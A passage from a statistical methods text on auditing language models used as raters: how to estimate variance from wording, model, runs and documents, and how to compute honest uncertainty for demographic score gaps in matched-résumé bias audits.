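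The result also depends on the choice of models and the statistical scale. In a follow-up on the safety task, disagreement about particular responses accounted for 61 percent of the variance among three leading commercial models, compared with 28 percent among three openly downloadable models. Messing's 44 percent becomes 87 percent in a logistic model, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes and magnifies differences near 0 and 100 percent. Disagreement between models is the largest source of variance on either scale, but the exact share shouldn't be applied to another task.

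An auditor therefore needs a pilot study. Messing suggests at least 30 documents, three wordings and five runs, or 450 calls per model, and at least two models if the auditor wants to measure their disagreement. A pilot with three models cost $16 for each format of the ideology task and ranked the components in the same order as the full experiment, but it underestimated the error of the final average by about a quarter for the 1-to-5 scale.

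### A small effect of wording on average

The table shows little effect from wording, but Messing's estimates for wording are a lower bound because a language model wrote the paraphrases. A change in wording can also alter individual scores without changing the average.

Hardy and Kim found this in their classroom transcripts. Prompting strategy alone accounted for about 2 percent of the variance, but the interval ran from 0 to 58 percent, so this estimate is very uncertain. The combination of model, prompting strategy and transcript accounted for another 14 percent. Changing the prompt had little effect on the overall error but changed which lessons a given model misjudged. These percentages aren't comparable with those in the table, because Hardy and Kim analysed the squared distance between a model's score and a measure of how much the pupils learned, rather than the scores themselves.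 Their prompts also differed in strategy, for example in asking for step-by-step reasoning, and not just in wording.

Sunkavalli tested a second wording of the rubric on some of the essays. In Portuguese, the models kept nearly the same order from lenient to severe, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In English, the correlation was 0.56, so the order depended partly on the rubric's wording. An auditor who tested the second wording only in Portuguese would have concluded that wording made little difference.

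### What ordinary confidence intervals leave out

An ordinary confidence interval for an average score reflects only the variation between documents. Messing checked whether the 95 percent interval from each of the 45 combinations of wording, model and temperature contained the average over all 45. For safety, 80 percent of the intervals did, compared with 49 percent for ideology on the 1-to-5 scale. Intervals that also included the other sources of variation contained the average 93 percent of the time in both tasks.

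Adding documents makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around an average that the configuration has shifted. In one of Messing's simulations, the coverage of ordinary intervals fell from 45 percent with 20 documents to 5 percent with 2,000. Messing set the effects of wording, model and temperature to similar sizes to make the pattern visible, so real coverage may be better. On the multiple-choice questions, ordinary intervals did as well as the corrected ones, because wording had little effect on two of the three models tested. These results are for an average score. A gap between groups has a different variance, because the rater's severity largely cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's.

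### Temperature zero and repeated runs

Repeated runs usually agree at temperature zero, but Messing points out that the uncertainty remains because the model's probabilities are still spread over several answers. Suppose a model would give a résumé a 4 with probability 0.55 and a 3 with probability 0.45. At temperature zero it returns 4 on every run, and the output doesn't show that 3 was almost as likely. A trivial change to the instruction could make it return 3 on every run instead. Runs at temperature zero can also differ. Messing cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which details such as numerical precision and batch size shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points at that setting.

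Sunkavalli had the models score most essays at a temperature of 0.7 and some again at zero. At zero, 38 to 100 percent of the variation between runs disappeared, depending on the model. The models' average scores moved by at most 9 points out of 1,000, so the differences of up to 219 points between models remained.

Varying the prompt's wording can reveal inconsistency even when repeated runs of the same prompt agree. Zhu simulated a judge whose errors depended only on the wording. Repeating one call would have given a perfect coefficient of 1, whereas scoring every document with each of three wordings gave an average dependability of 0.865. With so few wordings, estimates from individual studies ranged from about 0.67 to 0.99.

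Repeated runs help more when σ²(e) is larger, and it can be much larger than in Kishore's simulation. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three openly downloadable models judge the same texts three times. When the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source, alpha between runs ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. When they chose the better of two conversations, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. Taking the majority verdict of three runs improved accuracy on the summaries by 1 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. Switching off the randomness gave slightly lower accuracy than an average single run.

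Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried up to ten runs and found that alpha stayed about the same. This is expected because alpha describes the agreement between single runs, and extra runs only make the estimate of it more precise. The average score over ten runs is still more stable than the score from one run.

Most of Sunkavalli's models had little to gain from more runs. Nine of the 12 reached a self-consistency of 0.80 with one run, and the other three needed two. Greater stability didn't make the scores accurate. On three of the four English tasks, a second trained rater came at least as close to a trained rater's scores as the best model did, even when the model's scores were averaged over three runs. Two or three runs per combination are usually enough to estimate σ²(e). If it is small, further calls are better used on other wordings and models.

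### Severity changes when the model is updated

A consistency figure belongs to one version of a model. Sunkavalli compared five older models with their successors on the same Portuguese essays, and in all five cases the average score moved by more than chance could explain:

| Older and newer model | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
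| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so nobody could have predicted the second change from the first. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its results fall by about three quarters of a standard deviation without any change in its pupils' writing. Sunkavalli ran all the models through one hosting platform, so the platform may have caused some of the change, but a user would see the same shift either way.

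Agreement with human scores changed clearly in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would shift while agreement stayed the same. A fall in agreement can alert a user to an update, but it doesn't show the size or direction of the shift. Re-scoring a fixed set of essays shows both. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86 percent of the time, while the 19-point change in Opus required about 100. Re-scoring also requires either the old scores or access to the old model. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 midway through the study, before it had scored the English essays.

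A model update distorts an audit most when it happens between scoring the two versions of each matched document. If an auditor scores all the résumés with Black names on Monday and all those with White names on Tuesday, and the company updates the model overnight, any change in how severely it scores will look like a racial gap. Scoring both versions of a document in the same session, in random order, prevents this. The model version and scoring date belong in the published results.

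### A coefficient also depends on the documents

Both coefficients compare error with the variance between documents, so they depend on which documents are scored. Suppose the raters in Kishore's simulation scored a more uniform set of requests, with half the document variance but the same error. The generalizability coefficient for one configuration would fall from 0.74 to 0.59 even though the raters behaved as before. A more varied set would raise it.

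On Zhu's science answers, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 and an error-free judge both had a KR-20 of about 0.52. KR-20 measures how consistently the yes-or-no items on a checklist rank the answers. The two figures are close partly by luck, because Haiku's errors were concentrated in certain questions and answers. Errors scattered at random at the same rates would have produced about 0.47. In Zhu's simulations, a judge that was wrong on 10 percent of items had a KR-20 of 0.451 on one set of answers, and a judge that was wrong on 20 percent had 0.457 on a more varied set.

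Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, vary the instruction by adding typing errors, line breaks and synonyms. They then estimate the underlying quality of each text and compute what share of the variation in those estimates reflects real differences in quality. If that share is below 0.7, they conclude that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that this figure, too, depends on how much the texts differ.

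Choi and colleagues' own results support the objection. When seven models judged whether replies in a conversation were understandable, yes or no, all seven fell between 0.34 and 0.53. When they judged the coherence of replies from the same dataset, all seven fell between 0.79 and 0.86. Models that can judge coherence can probably also judge whether a reply makes sense, so the lower values more likely arose because nearly all the replies were understandable and a yes-or-no scale left little to tell them apart.

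The remedy is to report the error in score points as well. The square root of σ²(δ) is the typical error when comparing documents, and the square root of σ²(Δ) is the typical error in the level of a score. Neither includes the variance between documents. For one configuration in Kishore's simulation, a report might read: "For one run, with wordings and models both random, generalizability was 0.74 and dependability was 0.67. The typical error was 0.62 points for comparisons and 0.72 points for levels, on a scale from 0 to 5. The standard deviation between documents was 1.04 points." The report should then list all the variance components with their intervals. With only four wordings, Kishore's interval for σ²(q) ran from 0.016 to 0.996, and a reader who saw only the estimate of 0.053 would think it far more certain than it is.

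If correct scores exist for some of the documents, Zhu recommends computing the same coefficient from those scores and reporting it next to the one from the rater's scores. The rater's error rates should also be reported, separately for points it wrongly accepts and points it wrongly rejects. Haiku accepted 10.4 percent of the points that an answer had left out and rejected only 0.1 percent of those the answer contained. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of Haiku's 85 errors, so counting errors by line shows which lines to rewrite.

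The results should list unusable output separately. Haiku's replies to 30 of the 210 answers didn't contain ten clear verdicts, and Zhu's main analysis excludes those answers. With a pass mark of five points, Haiku made the right decision on 92.8 percent of the remaining 180 answers. Counting the 30 failures as errors lowers that to 79.5 percent.

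## Compute the uncertainty of the group gap

A reliability coefficient for scores doesn't give the uncertainty of a group gap, because subtracting one version's score from the other's removes most of what makes a rater unreliable. An ordinary G-study doesn't estimate the remaining variation, which is in the gap itself.

### What the subtraction removes

Both scores in a matched pair reflect the quality of the résumé, the severity of the wording and the model, and any tendency of the model to score that résumé unusually high or low. These effects cancel, which leaves the following difference D between the score under a group A name and the score under a group B name:

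D = γ + a(m) + b(q) + c(m, q) + h + (v_A − v_B) + (e_A − e_B)

The first four terms make up G(m, q), the configuration's average gap. The term h is the difference between this résumé's gap and that average, perhaps because the model favours men only for engineering jobs. The terms v_A and v_B are the effects of the two particular names, which may suggest an age or a social class as well as a group. The terms e_A and e_B are the noise in the two runs.

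In Kishore's simulated data, the subtraction would remove seven of the eight variance components. Only the run variance of 0.108 would remain, and it would count twice because each pair takes two calls. With 1,000 pairs and no other variation in the gap, the standard error would be √(2 × 0.108 / 1,000), or 0.015 points. If the auditor instead put A names on 1,000 résumés and B names on 1,000 different ones, the differences between résumés would stay in the comparison and the standard error would be 0.054. Reducing it to 0.015 would take nearly 14 times as many résumés.

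*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives the general rule that overall differences between stimuli cancel when every stimulus appears in both conditions, but become part of the error when each appears in only one. In one of its examples, people categorise computer-altered faces, and each face has one version closer to a typical White face and another closer to a typical Black face. Some faces may get slower responses than others, but this affects both conditions equally. If the researchers use photographs of real people, each face belongs to only one condition, so these differences no longer cancel. In a matched-pair audit, documents, wordings and models are like the altered faces, because each appears with both groups. Names are like the photographs, because a name typical of Black applicants can't also be typical of White ones, so anything else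 peculiar to that name stays in the gap.

A rater's severity cancels exactly when the group gap is a difference in average scores, but only roughly when it is a difference in approval rates. If a name multiplies the odds of approval by 1.22, it raises an approval rate of 50 percent by 5 points but a rate of 5 percent by only 1 point. A stricter instruction can therefore shrink a gap in approval rates without changing the name's effect on the odds.

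### Which terms shrink with more documents

Let τ² stand for a variance of the gap, to keep it apart from the σ² of the scores. An audit crosses n_d documents with n_q wordings and n_m models, uses n_v names per group, and makes n_r runs of each version. The variance of its average gap is:

Var(gap) = τ²(q)/n_q + τ²(m)/n_m + τ²(qm)/(n_q n_m) + τ²(d)/n_d + τ²(dq)/(n_d n_q) + τ²(dm)/(n_d n_m) + τ²(dqm)/(n_d n_q n_m) + 2σ²(v)/n_v + 2σ²(e)/(n_d n_q n_m n_r)

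| Term | What varies | Shrinks with more documents? |
|---|---|---|
| τ²(q)/n_q | A wording widens or narrows the gap in every model | No |
| τ²(m)/n_m | One model has a larger gap than another | No |
| τ²(qm)/(n_q n_m) | A wording changes the gap in one model only | No |
| 2σ²(v)/n_v | Names within a group get different scores | No |
| τ²(d)/n_d | Some documents show a larger gap than others | Yes |
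| τ²(dq), τ²(dm) and τ²(dqm) terms | A document's gap depends on the wording or model | Yes |
| 2σ²(e)/(n_d n_q n_m n_r) | Identical calls return different scores | Yes |

The formula assumes that each name appears equally often and has the same effect in every configuration. If a name does badly with only one model, the interaction between names and models adds its own terms, and using more documents doesn't reduce those either.

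Even with an unlimited number of documents, the variance therefore cannot fall below τ²(q)/n_q + τ²(m)/n_m + τ²(qm)/(n_q n_m) + 2σ²(v)/n_v. Judd and colleagues show how such a floor limits an experiment's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. In their example, participants respond to photographs of two groups, the true effect is half a standard deviation, and differences between photographs account for 30 percent of the variance. By their formula, an experiment with eight photographs has a power of about 20 percent even with an unlimited number of participants. With 32 photographs, the maximum rises to about 70 percent. An audit that runs thousands of résumés through one prompt is limited in the same way by its small number of prompts.

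Fixing a facet removes the variance terms that involve only that facet. When an employer makes a claim about the configuration it uses, the wording and the model are both fixed, so only documents, names and runs contribute to the uncertainty. When the claim is about five named models under any reasonable instruction, τ²(m)/n_m disappears but τ²(qm)/(n_q n_m) stays, because other wordings could have shifted those models' gaps.

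### A constructed example

Suppose an audit finds an average gap of 0.12 points in favour of group A on a five-point scale. Documents, names and runs together contribute 0.0004 to the variance of this average. The gap has a variance of 0.0036 between prompts (a standard deviation of 0.06) and 0.0064 between models (a standard deviation of 0.08). For simplicity, assume that prompt wording affects every model's gap in the same way, and that the 0.0004 is the same in every design. Each interval below is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

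| What the interval allows for | Variance of the average gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, names and runs only | 0.0004 | 0.020 | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| One prompt and one model, both random | 0.0004 + 0.0036 + 0.0064 = 0.0104 | 0.102 | −0.08 to 0.32 |
| Ten prompts and five models, both random | 0.0004 + 0.00036 + 0.00128 = 0.00204 | 0.045 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| Ten prompts and five models, models fixed | 0.0004 + 0.00036 = 0.00076 | 0.028 | 0.07 to 0.17 |

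The interval from 0.08 to 0.16 is correct for an employer that runs this prompt on this model. It is much too narrow for a paper whose title says that language models favour group A, because another prompt and another model could easily have produced no gap or a gap in the opposite direction. A study with one prompt and one model can't estimate the variance between prompts or between models, so to compute the wider interval the auditor would have to take both variances from a study that varied prompts and models.

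Testing ten prompts and five models brings the interval for the group gap back above zero. Treating the models as fixed narrows the interval further, but the result then applies only to those five models.

The multiplier of 1.96 assumes that the auditor knows the variances, and five models give only a rough estimate of one. A quantile from the t-distribution allows for this. It depends on the degrees of freedom, which are four for five models and nine for ten prompts. Judd and colleagues combine the terms with an approximation due to Satterthwaite:

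degrees of freedom = (V₁ + V₂ + …)² / (V₁²/f₁ + V₂²/f₂ + …)

Each V is one term's contribution to the variance, and each f is that term's degrees of freedom. If we treat the 0.0004 as known, the design with ten prompts and five models has about 10 degrees of freedom. The multiplier rises to 2.23 and the interval becomes 0.02 to 0.22. A more cautious auditor would use only the four degrees of freedom from the models, since the models contribute almost two thirds of the variance. The multiplier is then 2.78 and the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.25, so the gap is no longer clearly different from zero. With the models fixed, the correction barely changes the interval, which is 0.06 to 0.18.

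The same figures show where to spend more money. Doubling the number of models would reduce the variance by 0.00064, and doubling the number of prompts would reduce it by 0.00018. Adding documents, names and runs, even without limit, would reduce it by no more than 0.0004 in total.

### Reliable scores can hide an unreliable gap

The variances that made the interval so wide would have almost no effect on an estimate of score reliability. When the gap under some wording is 0.06 larger than average, the score of one version of each document rises by 0.03 and the score of the other falls by 0.03. This adds a quarter of the gap's variance to the variance of scores, or 0.0009 for prompts and 0.0016 for models. Kishore's components add up to 1.614, so adding 0.0025 would raise the total by about 0.15 percent and barely change the generalizability coefficient.

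An unreliable rater can still give a precise estimate of the gap. Suppose run noise had the same variance as the differences between Kishore's documents (1.089), and there were no other error. The generalizability coefficient for a single score would be 0.5, far too low for deciding about one applicant. But with 5,000 matched pairs, run noise would contribute a standard error of only 0.021 points to the gap, about the same as in the constructed example.

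So an auditor can't tell from a score's reliability coefficient, high or low, whether a group gap is reliable. The auditor has to estimate variance components for the gap itself.

### The same mistake in psychology

Clark (1973) gave psychologists the same warning about words in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Soon afterwards, Forster and Dickinson used simulations to compare the usual tests in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, and found that, in extreme cases, the tests reported a non-existent effect at least ten times as often as intended.

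In an earlier paper, *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny applied the argument to experiments on prejudice. Researchers in that field show participants pictures of particular Black and White people, then draw conclusions about reactions to Black and White people in general. The paper recommends mixed models that treat both participants and pictures as samples.

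*The generalizability crisis* (Yarkoni, 2022) extends the argument to everything that a researcher holds constant but means to generalise over, including instructions, tasks, experimenters and research sites. Leaving such a factor out of the statistical model amounts to assuming that its effect is exactly zero.

Yarkoni's main example is a replication of an experiment on eyewitness memory with more than 2,000 participants at 31 sites. Participants who described a criminal's face in words were later worse at recognising it. The replication team called the effect robust, but every site had used the same video of the same face. Yarkoni refitted the data with an extra variance for the choice of video. This variance could not be estimated from a single video, so Yarkoni set it to 0.05, less than the variance of 0.075 between sites. That was enough to make the 95 percent interval for the effect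 include zero.

Careful matching solves part of the problem. Schuurman (2011), summarising work by Raaijmakers and colleagues, notes that Clark's criticism assumes researchers draw the words for each condition at random. When they match the words or rotate them between conditions, differences between words bias the ordinary test much less. This is a good defence of matched résumés, but matching doesn't help with an instruction that changes the gap itself, because it removes differences in average score but not differences in the effect.

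Another reply is that wordings and models are not random draws from anything. Yarkoni accepts that the choice between fixed and random is pragmatic and depends on which idealisation is closer to the truth. But the objection has some merit. If every instruction that asks for reasons before the score gives a larger gap, that is a systematic difference worth reporting, and a single standard deviation across all wordings would hide it. An analysis can include such a feature as a fixed effect and still treat the remaining differences between wordings as random.

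The most serious problem is that Yarkoni assumes the extra variance in his example. Anyone can make a finding disappear by assuming enough variance, and a critic can always name another factor that might contribute to it. Yarkoni concedes that some factors can safely be ignored, such as what participants ate for breakfast three days earlier. But readers still need a way to judge whether the variance needed to overturn a particular finding is plausible.

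### The tipping point for a study with one prompt

That variance can be worked out from a published gap and its standard error. Let g be the gap, s the standard error from documents, names and runs, and τ the unknown standard deviation of the gap between prompts. With one prompt, the full standard error is √(s² + τ²). The gap can be told from zero as long as g is larger than 1.96 times this:

g > 1.96 √(s² + τ²)

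Squaring both sides and solving for τ gives the value at which the result tips:

τ* = √[(g/1.96)² − s²]

In the constructed example, g is 0.12 and s is 0.02, so τ* is √(0.00375 − 0.0004), or 0.058. The standard deviation between prompts is 0.06, slightly more than τ*, so a study of this model with a single prompt would not support a claim about the model across reasonable instructions, even though the study's interval of 0.08 to 0.16 excludes zero.

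When s is small, τ* is close to g/1.96, or about half of the gap. The gap then remains significant unless prompts typically differ from the average prompt by at least about half the gap. If a result was only just significant, less variation between prompts is enough to make it nonsignificant. For example, a gap of 0.05 with the same standard error of 0.02 loses significance when τ reaches 0.016, about a third of the gap. If the expression under the root is negative, the gap wasn't significant even before accounting for variation between prompts.

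If a study averaged over k wordings but left the variation between them out of its standard error, its tipping point is √k times as large as with one wording. Three wordings would raise the example's tipping point from 0.058 to 0.10. For a claim about language models in general, τ has to include differences between models as well as between prompts. In the example, that combined standard deviation is 0.10, so a result from one prompt on one model, with a tipping point of 0.058, fails by a wide margin.

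The tipping point is the amount of variation a finding can withstand, and estimating the actual amount requires a study that varied the prompts. The two amounts can be compared only if they are on the same scale and come from similar tasks. The comparison also favors the original study, because it uses 1.96 as though τ were known exactly. Failing it does not show that a finding is false, because the gap may well exist in the configuration tested and may exist in most others.

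### Gaps that cancel

Averaging the gap over configurations can hide discrimination. Suppose the gaps across all acceptable configurations are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08 points. Then 21 percent of configurations favour one group or the other by more than 0.10 points, about half of them in each direction. An audit that covered enough models and prompts would report an average gap near zero with a narrow interval, but an applicant to an employer that used one of those 21 percent would face a gap of more than 0.10 points. The gender gaps in Kline and colleagues' field experiment followed this pattern.

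The objection is correct that the average hides the spread across configurations, but the average still matters. Someone who applies to many employers meets many configurations, and gaps in opposite directions partly offset each other over those applications. If the gap is positive on average, a disadvantage remains and repeatedly falls on the same group. An audit should therefore report both the mean and the spread.

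The average gap may also not match the gap of any single configuration. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) show with simulations that an effect can appear at the group level even when no participant shows the pattern. Similarly, an average gap of 0.12 could arise when half the configurations have a gap of 0.24 and the other half have none.

In the constructed example, the mean is 0.12 and the combined standard deviation over prompts and models is 0.10. About 12 percent of configurations would favour group B, and 21 percent would favour group A by more than 0.20. An employer who buys an untested model and writes a new prompt can expect a gap between −0.10 and 0.34. This range stays wide however large the audit is, because it includes the variance between configurations as well as the uncertainty of the mean.

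Noise in each model's gap increases the spread between models, making them look more different than they are. Stanford AIMS Lab corrects for the same problem in estimates of models' ability by subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance. Suppose five models' gaps have a variance of 0.0089 and each gap has a standard error of 0.05. The corrected variance is 0.0089 − 0.0025 = 0.0064, and the standard deviation falls from 0.094 to 0.08. The standard errors used here should include only errors that differ between models. If all five models scored the same résumés with the same names, an unusual name that raised every model's gap equally would not increase the spread.

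With only five models, the spread is also very uncertain. Even if the individual gaps had no noise, an estimated standard deviation of 0.08 would have a 95 percent interval from about 0.05 to 0.23. If the mean gap is zero, the share of models with gaps beyond 0.10 in either direction could be anywhere from 4 percent to two thirds. Reporting "a fifth" without that range would understate the uncertainty in the spread, as the naive interval does for the mean.

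Gaps can also cancel across documents. A model that favours women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs may have an average gap of zero on a mixed set of résumés. In that case the auditor should report τ²(d), the variance of the gap across documents, as the main result and break the gap down by type of job. With one run per version, τ²(d) can't be separated from run noise. This doesn't affect the standard error of the average gap, because the paired differences already include both sources of variance, but the auditor needs repeated runs to claim that the gap varies between résumés.

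### Ranking models by bias

A buyer may want to know which of several models has the smallest gap. This calls for a coefficient in which the differences between models are the signal:

coefficient = τ²(m) / [τ²(m) + error]

The error includes only what could change the models' order. If all models score the same documents with the same names and wordings, shifts that affect every model equally drop out. What remains is:

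error = τ²(qm)/n_q + τ²(dm)/n_d + τ²(dqm)/(n_d n_q) + 2σ²(e)/(n_d n_q n_r)

Any interaction between names and models adds a further term.

In the constructed example, prompts shift the gap equally in every model. If the 0.0004 is error specific to each model, the coefficient is 0.0064/0.0068, or 0.94, even with one prompt. If the prompt variance of 0.0036 were instead entirely specific to each model, so that a wording's effect on one model's gap did not predict its effect on another's, the coefficient with one prompt would drop to 0.62, and raising it to 0.89 would take ten prompts. The average gap over the five models would become slightly more precise, because model-specific shifts average out over all fifty combinations. A design can therefore be precise enough to show that a group of models is biased but not precise enough to identify the most biased model.

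This coefficient describes the signed gap, not the reliability of the scores. A buyer who cares only about the gap's size should rank the models by distance from zero, and a shift shared by all the models can change that ranking even though it preserves their signed order. For example, if two models have gaps of −0.04 and 0.02, a wording that adds 0.05 to both moves them to 0.01 and 0.07. Their signed order stays the same, but the first model becomes the less biased one. A low coefficient isn't necessarily a problem, because the models may all have nearly the same gap, which leaves little to rank.

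### Noise shrinks a standardized gap

Many studies divide the gap by the standard deviation of the scores so that readers can compare results from different scales. Judd and colleagues define this standardized effect with every source of variance, including residual error, in the denominator. Run noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so it doesn't change the expected raw gap, but it shrinks the standardized gap by increasing the denominator.

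Suppose the raw gap is 0.12 and the scores would have a variance of 0.64 without run noise. The standardized gap is then 0.12/0.80, or 0.15. If run noise adds a variance of 0.36, the standard deviation rises to 1.00 and the standardized gap falls to 0.12, even though the model treats the two groups the same as before. Averaging several runs per document before computing the standard deviation would move the standardized gap back towards 0.15, so two studies of the same model can report different standardized gaps just because one made more calls. A more varied set of documents would also lower the standardized gap, because it adds variance to the scores. An audit should report the gap in points first and, if it standardizes, say which variances are in the denominator.

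Noise leaves the average raw gap unchanged only if the scores aren't capped or converted to pass or fail. It can narrow the gap when a model's scores would often exceed the top of the scale and are capped there. A pass mark has a stronger effect. Suppose a résumé has an expected score of 3.56 under name A and 3.44 under name B, and the pass mark is 3.5. Without noise, A always passes and B never does. With normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of one point, A passes 52 percent of the time and B 48 percent. The gap in approval rates falls from 100 percentage points to about 5, although the difference in expected score is still 0.12.

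### Fit a model with random slopes

The lme4 package can estimate these variances from a file with one row per score:

```
lmer(score ~ group
     + (1 + group | wording) + (1 + group | model)
     + (1 + group | wording:model)
     + (1 + group | document) + (1 + group | document:wording)
     + (1 + group | document:model)
     + (1 | document:wording:model)
     + (1 | name), data = ratings)
```

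The variable `group` is 0.5 for names from group A and −0.5 for names from group B, so its coefficient is the average gap. In `(1 + group | wording)`, the 1 is a random intercept, which lets wordings differ in severity, and `group` is a random slope, which lets the gap differ between wordings. The variance of that slope is the gap-by-prompt variance. Names have only an intercept because each name belongs to one group. With several runs per version, the term for document, wording and model can also have a slope.

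The slopes are easy to leave out because a model with `(1 | wording)` already includes a term for wording. That term only lets wordings differ in severity, which cancels out of the gap, so the model computes the gap's standard error as though every wording gave the same gap. Kishore's formula for the G-study contains only intercepts, which is right for the reliability of scores. Adding `group` to it as a single fixed effect would not give a valid interval for a gap that is meant to hold across wordings.

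Yarkoni simulated 20 experiments on the Stroop task, in which people respond more slowly when a colour word appears in a different colour. Each experiment had 20 new participants and 200 trials per participant. When the analysis left out differences between people, the interval from any one experiment excluded most of the other experiments' estimates. Adding an intercept and a slope for each person gave intervals of about the right width.

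Judd and colleagues code the groups as 1 and −1, which makes the coefficient half of the gap and the slope variances a quarter of those in the formula above. Coding the groups as 0 and 1 makes the coefficient the full gap, but the intercept variances then describe only the group coded 0.

An auditor can also subtract the two scores in each matched pair first and then model the gaps. The slopes become intercepts, and the formula is `gap ~ 1 + (1 | wording) + (1 | model) + (1 | wording:model) + (1 | document)` plus a term for each group's names. This version is easier to fit and gives the same average gap when no scores are missing.

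The full model may fail to converge, particularly with few wordings. Judd and colleagues recommend starting with every variance the design can estimate and, if necessary, dropping the higher-order combinations that are least likely to matter. The slopes for wording and language model should stay, since they capture the uncertainty the analysis is meant to measure. With three or four wordings, the software will sometimes estimate a slope variance of exactly zero, usually because the data contain too little information to separate the variance from noise. The interval is then as narrow as if the auditor had never varied the wording. A Bayesian version with a prior based on gaps measured in earlier studies avoids these zero estimates, and the auditor can report how much the interval changes under a wider or narrower prior.

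## Vary the instruction, the rubric wording and the response format

To estimate how much a group gap depends on the prompt, an auditor has to score the same matched pairs under several wordings. The auditor should write the wordings before seeing any scores, since adding or dropping wordings afterwards can steer the result.

### Build the set and cross it with every pair

Researchers can create eight wordings by combining three features with two options each: whether the instruction assigns a role, whether the rubric describes the best or the worst performance first, and whether the rubric comes before or after the document. If a different person writes each wording, the set will be more varied than a language model's paraphrases of one original. Each option appears in four of the eight wordings, so researchers can also check whether one feature, such as the role, explains most of the differences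 in results between wordings. All eight must satisfy the rules for admissible rewording.

Both versions of every pair then go through every wording. An auditor who scored version A under a strict wording and version B under a lenient one would mistake the difference in severity for a gap. With 200 pairs, eight wordings and one run, the audit takes 3,200 calls per model. Suppose it gave these average gaps, in points on a five-point scale (the numbers are invented):

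| Wording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The eight gaps have a variance of 0.0024, but some of that is noise. The auditor estimates this noise by taking each pair's gap under each wording, subtracting the pair's average and the wording's average, adding back the overall mean, and computing the variance of the results. If that variance is 0.18, the noise variance in an average over 200 pairs is 0.18/200, or 0.0009. The gap-by-prompt variance is then 0.0024 − 0.0009 = 0.0015, a standard deviation of about 0.04.

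This is below 0.058, the tipping point calculated earlier for a gap of 0.12 from a single prompt, so that finding would probably hold across these wordings. But with only eight wordings, the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.01 to 0.10, and much of that range is above the tipping point.

If the budget allows only one wording per pair, the auditor can assign wordings to pairs at random. The average gap then still covers all eight wordings, but the estimate of how much the wordings differ gets noisier because each wording is tested on different documents.

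### Wording that moves every score and wording that moves the gap

Changing the instruction can shift all the scores substantially while barely changing the gap between groups. Keita and colleagues had five models estimate salaries while playing two roles. One was a recruiter working under time pressure with no training in avoiding bias. The other was a senior human-resources expert with fairness training who uses standardized frameworks. The male and female versions of each résumé differed in some descriptive words as well as in name and pronouns, so the gaps below aren't due to gender alone.

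| Model | Change in average salary, recruiter to senior expert | Male minus female, recruiter | Male minus female, senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +$2,930 | $1,130 | $829 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −$310 | $899 | $756 |
| DeepSeek | +$3,970 | $1,924 | $1,763 |
| Llama | +$6,960 | $2,082 | $2,715 |
| Mistral | −$9,310 | $2,088 | $2,301 |

Mistral's average salary fell by more than $9,000, while its gap changed by about $200. Some of the fall may have a technical cause, because many of Mistral's answers as the senior expert came from a separate run on local hardware. The gap shrank slightly in three models and grew in the other two, although a role that mentions fairness training is not a neutral paraphrase and might have been expected to shrink it.

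Another change to the same prompt moved the gap much more. Each model received the whole résumé, with an instruction to base the salary on either "the entire profile" or "the name only". For the recruiter role, the name-only instruction raised DeepSeek's gap from $1,924 to $3,486 and Mistral's from $2,088 to $4,846. The gap grew in eight of the ten combinations of model and role, all except the two with Llama. Keita and colleagues call this a stress test because the instruction invites the model to use the name. The name-only wording doesn't belong in the set of admissible wordings, but it shows how much a single clause can change a gap if it directs attention to the cue.

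Small edits to the scoring instruction barely changed the gap in scores between ethnic groups in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested models on anonymised résumés that still carried subtle markers of ethnicity. The original prompt told the models to use the full range of scores and be precise. One variant dropped that sentence, and another replaced it with a request to give identical candidates identical scores. Four smaller models scored all 4,100 résumés with each prompt. The average normalised difference between the best-scoring and worst-scoring groups was 0.067 with the original prompt, 0.064 without the sentence and 0.061 with the replacement. The order of the groups is better evidence, because this difference would be positive even if the groups differed only by chance. In the eight reruns (four models with two edited prompts), the top group was always Chinese or Caucasian,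 and the bottom group was Malay or Tamil in seven. The prompts differ by only one sentence, so the gap might still change with larger edits.

The text around the instruction can matter too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that agentic (assertive and competitive) language in a job advert lowered six models' recommendation scores for women by 0.82 on a scale from 1 to 10 and left men's scores unaffected. The effect on women disappeared when the models played job seekers and rated their own interest in the post. An auditor who varies the instruction but always uses the same advert would miss the effect of the advert's wording.

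These studies come close to measuring the gap-by-prompt variance, but none provides an estimate that could be compared with a tipping point. Keita and colleagues used instructions that aren't interchangeable, and *Small Changes, Big Impact* used instructions that are nearly identical. The larger studies of prompt sensitivity mostly measured something other than a group gap.

### Agreement with stereotypes under five wordings

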